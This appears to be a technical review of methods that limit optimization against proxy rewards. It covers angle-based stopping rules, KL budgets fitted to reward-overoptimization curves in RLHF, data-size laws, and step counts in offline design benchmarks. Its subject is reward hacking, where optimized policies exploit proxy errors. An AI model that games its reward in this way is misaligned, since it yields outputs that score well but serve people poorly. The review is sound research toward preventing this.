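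The stopping point is also sensitive to θ near the threshold. Raising the estimate of θ from 11° to 12° moves the stopping point from the corner back to the wall. On a path made of straight segments, the rule can stop only where the path turns.

### How strict the rule is

Theorem 1 applies to any two policies, so a developer can also use it to compare the corner with the starting point. The straight line between them makes an angle of 33.7° with the proxy, so the corner is better than the start under every true reward within 56.3° of the proxy. With θ = 20°, full optimization is certain to improve the assistant, and the stopping rule protects only against losing part of that improvement.

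According to Corollary 1, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path. This holds in the square, where the worst-case gain is 0.479 at the wall and 0.419 at the corner, but it fails in some larger problems. For example, with a third question, a proxy of (0.6, 0.7, 0.387), a start at (1, 0.65, 0.6) and θ = 30°, the path slides along the wall x = 1 to (1, 1, 0.79). There the proxy gain per unit of distance drops to 0.387, which is below sin 30° = 0.5, so the rule stops. Among all true rewards of length 1 within 30° of the proxy, the smallest gain over the start is 0.157 at that point and 0.171 at the final corner (1, 1, 1). The rule can therefore stop before the best worst-case point, but it can't stop after it, because every step before the stop raises the true return under every candidate reward.

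Karwowski and colleagues also bound how far the stopped policy can fall short of the best policy. For rewards of length 1 that are an angle θ apart, the shortfall is at most the diameter of the polytope minus cos θ times the distance traveled. In the square with θ = 20° this gives 1.41 − 0.48, or about 0.94, while the largest shortfall for such a reward is 0.21. The proof assumes that the true gain is at least cos θ times the distance, which is guaranteed on the first straight segment but not after a turn. For larger problems they suggest 2/(1−γ) as a crude estimate of the diameter, or 200 for γ = 0.99. With that estimate, the bound is about as uninformative as the guarantee behind MBPO.

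### The experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments where they could calculate everything exactly:

- Grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where the agent looks for a rewarding final cell. In one version, called Path, a route with no penalties leads there.
- Cliff, a grid whose bottom row is a cliff. An agent next to it slips over the edge with probability 0.5.
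- Environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions.
- Trees with 2 to 9 levels, where half of the leaves end the episode and the others lead back to the root.

For each environment they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies at increasing distances from it by mixing in more of the other. They controlled the strength of optimization in two ways. One adds a bonus for random behavior and gradually shrinks it. The other chooses each action with a probability that depends on its estimated value, and gradually concentrates on the best action. Both approximate steepest ascent, and their results barely differed.

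Across the 30,400 data points in the full sweep, the rule eliminated the drops in true return that otherwise occurred in 19.3% of them. Karwowski and colleagues had generated both rewards and knew the exact angle between them, so the result confirms the theorem under ideal conditions. However, stopping lost a lot of true reward. The table shows how much, with ranges covering the two kinds of optimization.

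| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

Stopping sometimes came out ahead, by up to 62% on Path, and it lost less when θ was small. But even among the runs that did have a drop, which are the ones the rule is meant for, stopping usually lost more return than it saved unless the drop was large. A line fitted to those runs puts the loss from stopping at 0.388 minus 1.863 times the size of the drop, where 1 is the full range between the worst and the best possible return. On this line, stopping helps only when the drop exceeds about 0.21. The fit explains just 23% of the variation, so stopping can help or hurt in an individual run.

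Typical drops were much smaller. In separate runs on environments with random transitions, the fitted average drop was about 0.01 at γ = 0.9, including runs with no drop. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the method suits cases where avoiding a decline matters more than performance.

### Where the angle could come from

Setting θ too large stops training early and loses some reward. Setting it too small is much worse, because the guarantee no longer holds and the policy may lose as much as it would without the rule. In the square, a developer who assumes 10° when the true angle is 20° trains to the corner, as if there were no rule. Departing from steepest ascent is less harmful. The rule may then stop at a poor point, but no earlier step can have lowered the true return.

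Karwowski and colleagues suggest two sources for θ. When the proxy comes from reward learning, the learning algorithm and the amount of data might imply a bound. However, *STARC* notes that researchers typically don't know when a given algorithm will, with high probability, learn a reward that is safe to optimize. The second source is an estimate of the angle from measurements of the true reward on a sample of cases, for instance by asking experts.

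The rule needs an upper bound on θ, but a sample gives only an estimate. The angle weights every state-action pair equally, however rarely a policy visits it. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward perfectly on a fraction f of all pairs and is unrelated to it on the rest. If the rewards have similar sizes everywhere and the projection changes little, cos θ is about f. A proxy that is perfect on a quarter of all pairs has θ ≈ 76°, so the rule allows only steps within about 14° of the proxy and will probably stop the first time the optimization path turns. Reducing θ to 26° requires a match on 90% of all pairs, including pairs that appear in no dataset.

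*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) used regression to predict rewards for transitions missing from the sample in a simulated grid of bouncing balls. The regression was effective when the reward was a simple combination of state and action features, but did poorly when the reward was sinusoidal or random.

If the true reward can be queried only sparingly, the rule can also indicate when to query it. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a loop that starts from a random proxy and an angle of 90°. Whenever the next step fails the test, the loop queries an oracle, such as a panel of experts, for a better proxy and a tighter angle. They prove that the loop ends at the policy that is optimal under the true reward if every angle the oracle supplies is valid and the angles shrink to zero. They did not test the loop in experiments.

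### The cost of measuring occupancy

The rule also needs the distance between successive policies in the polytope. Listing the polytope's corners is impossible even for an environment with 100 states and 3 actions, which has 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) deterministic policies. The projection has a direct formula, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row per state, which is too slow for large environments. The main experiments therefore used the two approximations to steepest ascent.

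In larger problems a developer could estimate occupancy by running the policy many times, though Karwowski and colleagues describe this as potentially expensive and noisy. The noise also inflates the estimated distance between policies, because even two samples from the same policy generally differ. The proxy gain per unit of distance then looks smaller than it is, so the rule tends to stop too soon.

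*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) estimates occupancy with less computation. It trains a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two sources of data apart, to estimate the ratio between the current policy's occupancy and that of a reference policy. It uses this ratio to train against a worst-case reward, not to decide when to stop.

### Approximation or generalization

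A commenter on the Alignment Forum summary objected that assuming a bounded angle leaves out the central problem. The commenter argued that if a proxy is within ε of the true objective everywhere, fully optimizing it gives a result at most 2ε worse than the true optimum, so there is little to worry about. The commenter's examples of Goodhart's law are proxies that fail completely in new conditions, such as a bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes.

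The 2ε argument also holds in the polytope. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026), which studies decision problems whose losses change from round to round, proves it for predicted losses. If the prediction is within ε for every policy, the policy that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the true best. If every suboptimal corner is more than 2ε worse than the best, the policy that looks best is optimal. A developer who could certify a small uniform error would therefore have little need for a stopping rule.

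The objection does not contradict the theorem, because a proxy that collapses on unfamiliar states has a large θ, and with the correct θ the rule stops early. But the developer has to know that θ is large before seeing the states where the proxy collapses, and cannot learn this from the starting policy's data.

Another reader doubted that the results carry over to practice, arguing that random reward functions are an implausible model of real errors and that reinforcement learning on language models is probably nothing like steepest ascent in a polytope. Karwowski and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by mixing the rewards, which produces proxies at many distances, but every error they tested still had a random direction.

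In later theory, limited optimization can still be safe when full optimization isn't. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under one condition on the environment, a few bits of information about the true reward are enough for some proxy to improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The theorem gives no procedure for finding the right constraint.

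*Dual-Frontier* (2026) applies the angle test to single gradient steps computed in a learned world model, rather than to whole policies. If the true gradient is within distance b of the learned gradient, and b is less than the learned gradient's length h, the angle between the two is below 90° and a small enough step along the learned gradient improves the true return. When the reward is also learned, a uniform reward error of ε adds G·ε·H(H+1)/2 to b, where H is the number of steps and G bounds how strongly one action's log-probability responds to the policy's parameters. For 100 steps, the added term is 5,050·G·ε. *Dual-Frontier* notes that a discrepancy measured on samples is not a uniform bound unless it is separately certified, and θ has the same problem.

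## Setting a divergence budget from fitted curves and data size

Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an angle that developers rarely know and occupancy distances that take a lot of computation. A divergence budget removes the need to compute those distances. For a language model, a developer can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the current policy and comparing the log-probabilities that it and the starting policy assign to them. The developer still has to choose the size of the budget.

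Early work chose the divergence budget by trial and error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies under a range of KL penalties and compared their summaries. Optimization at first improved the summaries and later made them worse, but finding the turning point required judging the output of every policy. Two later proposals set the budget in advance, one from a curve fitted in a controlled experiment and the other from the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

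### The experiment behind the curves

Gao and colleagues used the setting of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They labeled the comparisons without noise, always marking the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policy in the main experiments had 1.2 billion. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

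For best-of-n the divergence has a formula. Rank every response that the starting policy might give by its proxy score, and let u be the fraction that score lower. A single random response has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density gives

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

The formula is exact only if no two responses tie and no single response has a noticeable probability. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can move the policy by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the gap between the formula and the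 exact divergence is unbounded. A best-of-n budget computed from the formula can therefore overstate how far the policy has moved.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

With d = √KL, these curves fit the gold scores:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping point in each case.

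For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where KL = α²/(4β²) and the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is its location.)

For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative of the fitted gold-score curve to zero gives α − β ln d − β = 0. The curve therefore peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where KL = exp(2α/β − 2) and the gold score is β·exp(α/β − 1).

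The second formula has the ratio α/β inside an exponential, so a small error in either coefficient moves the peak far. The values below are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | KL at the peak if β is 10% lower | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 7.72 | +23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 11.52 | +56% |

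Lowering β by 10% raises the peak KL by 23% for best-of-n, whatever the coefficients. If the curve peaks at n ≈ 1,400, the peak moves to n ≈ 6,100. For reinforcement learning, the increase grows with α/β. A curve that peaks at 100 nats has α/β ≈ 3.3, and the same change in β more than doubles its peak KL.

An error in the peak's location matters less than it appears from these numbers, because both curves are flat near the top. For any α and β, a run that stops at x times the value of d at the peak keeps x(2 − x) of the peak gain under the best-of-n form and x(1 − ln x) under the reinforcement learning form.

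| KL used, relative to KL at the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

The 56% error in the example above reduces the gain by only about 3%. Setting the budget at half the right value loses less of the gain than setting it at double, so a developer who is unsure should choose the lower figure.

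### How far to trust the shapes

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new gold scores well. This is good evidence for the form, since the new data could have contradicted it.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning form is weaker because the form was chosen for fitting and extrapolating better than the alternatives tried. It can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixed that but made the extrapolations substantially worse.

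Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the form on methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning form had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n form, did about as well as the reinforcement learning form.

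That tie matters for stopping because the two shapes can fit the data about equally well but peak at different divergences. For example, the reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5 differs by at most 4% between 1 and 4 nats from the best-of-n curve that matches it at those two points. But the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 7.4 nats and the best-of-n curve at 3.8. A developer with measurements up to 4 nats couldn't tell from the fit whether the run had just passed its best point or was only about halfway to it.

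### What moves the coefficients

With 90,000 training comparisons and a fixed policy size, α and β for best-of-n changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy sizes and let only β vary. Since β falls as the proxy grows, larger reward models allow a larger divergence budget. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data.

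Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger one started from a higher score and gained less. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

More data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the fitted coefficients did not follow a clean trend in the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training for four passes over the same data did not.

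Fresh comparisons gathered during training have a predictable effect if the curve holds. Suppose developers retrain the reward model k times, α and β stay the same, and the values of d from successive rounds add up. Then the gold score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which peaks at d = k·exp(α/β − 1). Each round runs to the old peak, and then a new reward model takes over. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which did run several rounds, the best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

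Fitting any of these curves requires the gold score at many points. A developer without a gold model can't recover α and β from the proxy scores. Fits to those scores have a much lower β and underestimate the proxy score at high KL. A developer who borrows coefficients from the published experiment is assuming the same kind of prompts, labels and reward model. The curves describe averages over many prompts, and the gold scores for a single question fluctuate.

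For best-of-n, a developer who can collect some true scores may not need a fitted curve. The chosen response's proxy rank u, scaled from 0 to 1, has density n·u^(n−1), so one pool of responses with both proxy and true scores can be used to calculate the true score for every n up to the pool's size. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, base their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, on a one-time calibration of this kind. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, warn against extending a rising curve beyond the pool. Best-of-n depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of responses, and a small pool contains too few of them.

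### A budget from the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, look for the dependence on data size that Gao and colleagues couldn't pin down. They start from a simplified model of selection:

- There is a large collection of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
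- A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p.
- The dataset has M comparisons between pairs of responses. Whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which responses will suit the prompt.
- The starting policy chooses without knowledge of the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The optimized policy uses the comparisons and may diverge from the starting policy by at most K nats.

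Their theorem limits the gain, which is the optimized policy's average true reward minus μ:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M.

**The limit from K.** For any quantity f, its average under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus ln(average of e^f under the starting policy). Choose f = t·(reward − μ) for some positive t. Under the starting policy the chosen response has a normally distributed reward, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

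gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the rest, because rewards are independent. At best, then, the policy gets the highest reward among the suitable responses in those 2M, or the average μ if that is higher. Let Z be the excess of this best reward over μ. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and minimizing over t as before shows that the average of Z is at most σ·√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

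The theorem also covers noisy labels, and nothing in it depends on how the proxy learns from them.

To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. A policy can then draw about e^K suitable responses at random from that set and choose the best. As K and p√(2M) grow, the gain approaches σ·√(2·min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) or better. With p = 1, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, and a smaller p widens the gap.

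They advise letting the divergence budget K grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes the data, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. The table gives the K at which each bound stops rising.

| Comparisons M | p | Lower bound stops rising at | Upper bound stops rising at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.8 nats | 7.6 nats |
| 30,000 | 1 | 5.5 nats | 11.0 nats |
| 300,000 | 1 | 6.7 nats | 13.3 nats |
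| 300,000 | 0.01 | 2.0 nats | 8.7 nats |

With p = 1, the factor of √2 in the gain becomes a factor of 2 in the budget. With p = 0.01, the two budgets for 300,000 comparisons differ by a factor of more than 4. For best-of-n, KL grows with ln n, so the range for 300,000 comparisons and p = 1 is n ≈ 2,100 to n ≈ 1.6 million. A developer can use these results to decide how to change the budget as data grows, but not to choose its absolute size.

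### The experiment with a 70B gold model

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a public reward model, as the gold model. Their proxies were Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot comparison site and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy size, they trained ten reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They applied best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score on each curve.

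That peak score rose roughly linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the fit a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size and label type, including noisy labels that reversed about a third of the preferences, the √(ln M) fit explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

They also replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy score to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They got nearly the same results, but they did not train any policies.

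This is strong evidence that the achievable gain grows very slowly with data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* similarly reports that each doubling of the comparisons, from 8,000 to 64,000, raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1%. The fits are less useful for telling √(ln M) from ln M, because the two are almost linearly related over the experiment's range of M, with a deviation of about 4% of the range. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, ln M fitted slightly better.

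### Objections to the data-size law

The advice concerns the location of the peak, but the experiment measures only its height. Aouad and colleagues chose n by looking at the gold scores, which a developer without a gold model can't do, and then fitted only the resulting maximum against M. Their largest n also corresponds to only 8 nats. With p = 1, the upper estimate of the budget exceeds 8 nats for any dataset of more than about 1,500 comparisons, so the experiment could not have shown a peak at that estimate.

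The probability p is also unknown. Aouad and colleagues call it "stylized" and say it measures how well preference data generalizes across prompts. Taken literally, it is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Their test prompts did not appear in the training data, so almost none of the compared responses would have suited them, and the literal model would predict almost no gain. The proxies still gained, because a neural network learns features that carry over from one response to another.

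The independence assumption rules this out. If the reward depends on features that responses share, a comparison carries information about responses outside the dataset, and the limit from M no longer holds. If ten features determined the reward completely, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to learn it for every possible response, so the true budget could be much larger than ln(1 + 2pM). It could also be much smaller, because training doesn't extract all the information in the comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons was close to chance, yet the law with p = 1 allows between 3.8 and 7.6 nats.

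M alone is also an unreliable measure of data. In their main experiment, Aouad and colleagues raised M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so prompt variety grew along with M. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) examined four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that, for most datasets on most tasks, using more of the dataset did not improve the reward model, so composition may matter more than size.

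The most important objection is that the theorem predicts a plateau, not a decline. Beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM), the upper limit stops rising. The constructed proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so every policy's average proxy score equals its average true reward, and an excessive budget does no harm. The decline that makes stopping necessary must come from something outside the theorem, namely a trained proxy that overrates some responses.

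Mroueh includes such an overestimate. Assume that the starting policy's proxy scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with scale σ, and that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to divergence, at a rate δ. Then

true gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL) − δ·KL′

where KL is the divergence of the policy optimized on the proxy, and KL′ is the divergence of the policy that the same optimization would produce with the true reward. If the two divergences are about equal, the right side becomes d(√2·σ − δd). This is the best-of-n form of Gao and colleagues with α = √2·σ and β = δ, and it peaks at KL = σ²/(2δ²). The budget then depends on how badly the proxy overestimates, and data size matters only by reducing δ. Measuring δ requires the true reward.

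The normal distribution is also only an approximation. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed left, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. They present the good fits as a sign that the law still holds despite this skew. But the shape of the proxy's errors probably matters more than the shape of the true rewards. Gui and colleagues show that if the true reward is bounded and the proxy adds independent normal errors, best-of-n never makes the true reward fall. With heavy-tailed errors, the true reward eventually returns to the average of a random response. The number of comparisons doesn't determine which kind of error a proxy makes.

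Finally, the law describes a policy that uses KL efficiently, but reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the first-round policies fell to negative gold scores only beyond about 200 nats, and combining all the comparisons helped most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. A budget of 13 nats would end such a run long before it reached 50.

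## Choosing the number of gradient steps against a learned surrogate

A divergence budget suits a policy because a policy spreads probability over many outputs. Solving a design problem produces one object, such as a DNA sequence or a set of limb lengths for a robot, and the KL divergence between distributions that each put all their probability on a different object is infinite. Developers therefore limit the search by choosing T, the number of gradient steps to take against the surrogate.

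### Offline design tasks

Researchers call the search for better designs from fixed measurements offline model-based optimization, or offline design. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, collected eight tasks of this kind into a benchmark that much later work uses. Four of them show the range:

- **Superconductor.** A design is a list of 86 numbers that give the amount of each chemical element in a material. The goal is a high critical temperature, below which the material conducts electricity without resistance.
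- **TF Bind 8.** A design is a DNA sequence of eight letters, and the goal is strong binding to a particular protein.
- **Ant Morphology.** Sixty numbers describe the size, orientation and position of a simulated four-legged robot's limbs. The goal is speed.
- **Hopper Controller.** A design is a whole policy, namely the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated hopping robot. The data consists of 3,200 sets of weights and their returns.

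Gradient ascent on the surrogate usually starts from some of the designs with the best measured scores. For DNA, it adjusts the log-probability of each letter at each position.

### Why the data cannot validate T

To validate the number of gradient steps, T, a developer would have to measure the designs that gradient ascent reaches after, say, 10, 50 and 200 steps. The dataset has no scores for these designs because they are new.

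Holding out data helps only a little in choosing the number of gradient steps, because the ascent passes through other designs that remain unmeasured. A developer could withhold the best 20% of the measured designs, fit the surrogate to the rest and check whether it gives the withheld designs high scores. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) tests surrogates this way on high-scoring designs that the benchmark leaves out of its training data. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) uses a held-out set to choose among models, but Kim and colleagues caution that such a set may leave less high-scoring data for training.

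T is also hard to interpret without the step size η. Design-Bench rescales every coordinate of a continuous design to mean 0 and variance 1, so a typical design with d coordinates lies about √d from the average one. A common step size on these tasks is 0.05·√d. If the surrogate's gradient has length g along the path, T steps move a design at most 0.05·T·g times that typical distance. With g = 0.4, 50 steps can move a design by the typical distance, and 200 steps can move it four times as far. Halving η and doubling T gives roughly the same final design.

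### Fixed counts in Design-Bench

Design-Bench forbids any use of the true objective during optimization, even to tune settings. For plain gradient ascent, it recommends a learning rate small enough that each step raises the predicted score, but it gives no similar test for choosing the number of steps, T. Trabucco and colleagues used a fixed number and wrote that "an offline criterion to select this parameter is future work".

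Plain ascent took a fixed 200 steps from each of the 128 best designs in the data. The headline figure is the best true-objective score among the 128 resulting designs, averaged over eight runs. The table also gives the median of the 128. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best in the full dataset, which includes designs that the benchmark hides from the optimizer. The last two columns give the results for conservative objective models (COMs), a method that takes 50 steps against a more cautious surrogate.

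| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent, best of 128 | Plain ascent, median | COMs, best of 128 | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Ant Morphology | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| D'Kitty Morphology (another robot) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On Ant, plain gradient ascent made good designs much worse. On D'Kitty, it looks harmless judged by the best of 128 designs, but the median design's score fell a lot. Reporting the best of many designs can therefore hide overoptimization, although a laboratory that can run 128 tests would care mostly about the best one.

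### When plain ascent does well

On TF Bind 8 and Superconductor, plain ascent's median score was higher than both the score of the best measured design and the median score of COMs. Trabucco and colleagues found plain ascent competitive with more complex methods on four of the benchmark's eight tasks.

The training data for TF Bind 8 contains half of all possible eight-letter sequences, so gradient ascent can reach few sequences that are very different from anything measured. Further steps in the same direction also leave the sequence unchanged once the ascent has settled which letter is most probable at each position.

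Superconductor has a different explanation. The benchmark scores new materials with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, instead of making and measuring them. The forest's predictions are averages of measured values, so they can't fall below the lowest measurement, and they become constant far outside the data. A design far outside the data may therefore lose little score even if the real material would be useless. The forest agrees well with held-out measurements (a rank correlation of about 0.92), but that check doesn't cover the designs that an optimizer produces.

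Ant and D'Kitty use a physics simulator, which has no such floor. Trabucco and colleagues also show that a small change in the orientation of one of D'Kitty's legs can sharply reduce its performance. Plain ascent's good results on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that 200 steps would be safe for a new material or a larger molecule.

### Conservative objective models

Instead of looking for the right T, a developer can train the surrogate so that T matters less. The same four researchers had proposed this a year earlier. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate f̂ as follows:

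1. Draw measured designs at random from the data.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each on the current f̂. The resulting designs are the ones whose scores f̂ is most likely to overestimate.
3. Update f̂ to reduce its squared error on the measured designs plus a penalty, α·(average f̂ on the ascended designs − average f̂ on the measured designs).
4. Repeat, with new ascended designs each time, because f̂ has changed.

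After training, the method again runs 50 steps of ascent from the best measured designs to produce its answer. The step count matches the one used in training so that the final ascent stays in the region where training has already lowered predictions.

The penalty's weight α rises automatically until the average prediction on the ascended designs exceeds the average on the measured ones by no more than a threshold τ, which is 0.5 for continuous tasks and 2 for discrete ones. Scores are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so on a continuous task, 50 steps of ascent from the measured designs may raise their predicted scores by at most half a standard deviation on average.

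The shape of the surrogate determines whether the penalty can create a stopping point. If f̂ is a straight line with slope w, fifty steps of size η move every design by 50ηw, so the penalty is α·50ηw². The penalty flattens the line, but the ascent continues forever at a lower speed unless the slope reaches zero. A neural network can bend downward outside the data and form a peak where the ascent settles.

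If α is large enough, the method's average prediction on the ascended designs is provably no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that f̂ can change much more steeply than the true function. The practical algorithm sets α through τ, so it doesn't check that α is large enough. The average in the theorem also covers ascents from the whole dataset, whereas the final ascent starts from the best designs, where errors may be different.

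### The stability experiment

Trabucco and colleagues tested the claim about T by plotting the true score after every ascent step, for COMs and for an ordinary surrogate. The ordinary surrogate produced good designs when the number of steps was tuned by hand, but the scores soon fell as the ascent continued. With COMs the scores stayed high. They used these curves only for analysis and kept T = 50 for every task.

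This is direct evidence that conservative training widens the range of acceptable step counts. But a curve can also be flat because the search gains little. In the table above, the median COMs design was about as good as the best measured design on D'Kitty and slightly worse on Superconductor and Ant. On Ant, the penalty prevented the collapse seen with plain ascent, and the large gain came from the better designs among the 128.

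In another test, on Hopper Controller and a DNA task, larger values of τ surprisingly made the curves more stable, even though they permit more overestimation. One possible reason is that a very tight constraint distorts the surrogate's fit to the data, a problem that Design-Bench's tuning guide also mentions.

*Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (Qi, Su et al., 2022) trains a surrogate to give unfamiliar designs average scores instead of low ones. The surrogate converts a design into features and predicts a score from them. A second network learns to distinguish the features of measured designs from those of optimized ones, while the surrogate learns to make them indistinguishable. When optimized designs are far from the data, this removes the information that separates good designs from bad ones, so their predicted scores move toward the dataset's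 average. The best measured designs then have higher predicted scores than distant ones, so gradient ascent tends to stay near them. This method also uses 50 gradient steps.

### Capping the search with a classifier

A developer can also leave the surrogate unchanged and measure how far the search has moved from the data. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, from *Beyond the training set* (Damani, Brookes and colleagues, 2023), which uses a classifier to separate measured designs from optimized ones and lets users limit T.

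The method runs the search first and collects the designs it produces. It then trains a network to output ρ(x), the probability that design x came from the search and not from the measured data. Let p_search and p_data be the densities of the two groups. With equal weight on each group, the average training loss at x is

−p_data(x)·ln(1 − ρ) − p_search(x)·ln ρ

Setting its derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives

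ρ/(1 − ρ) = p_search(x)/p_data(x)

The classifier's output estimates how much more common a design is in the search than in the data. For example, a cutoff of ρ = 0.9 excludes designs that are more than nine times as common in the search as in the data.

Damani and colleagues use the score to filter individual designs, through a cutoff, a quota for each range of scores, or a formula that weighs the score against the predicted benefit. A developer can turn the cutoff into a limit on T by ending each trajectory at the last step before ρ passes it. This requires no evaluations of the true objective, but the researchers leave the choice of cutoff to the user's tolerance for risk.

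They also tested the underlying problem directly. They optimized the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, made sequences from every stage of the search and measured them in the laboratory. The surrogate had low error on held-out data, but its error increased dramatically along each trajectory as its predictions rose. Most sequences from the later stages failed basic requirements for a working protein. Such evidence is rare because ordinary projects would not pay to measure designs that are probably bad.

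A surrogate is likely to fail where p_data is small, and p_search shouldn't matter, but the classifier's score ρ depends on both. Damani and colleagues use the ratio because it is much easier to estimate than p_data alone, and they argue that p_data dominates the difference between nearby designs. Still, ρ depends on which steps supplied the search designs. Adding many late designs to the training set spreads p_search over a wider region and can lower the score of an early design that hasn't changed.

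Distance from the data doesn't measure the surrogate's error. In the one-dimensional example from the background section, the classifier would give the same outputs whether the true score peaked or kept rising. A strict cutoff can also exclude some of the best designs.

### Learned step sizes and ranking losses

Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Chemingui and colleagues that learns the step size. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that takes the current design as input and chooses the learning rate for the next step. The policy could end the search by choosing a rate near zero. But it learns from the surrogate's predictions, and Kim and colleagues warn that it may exploit the surrogate's errors outside the data.

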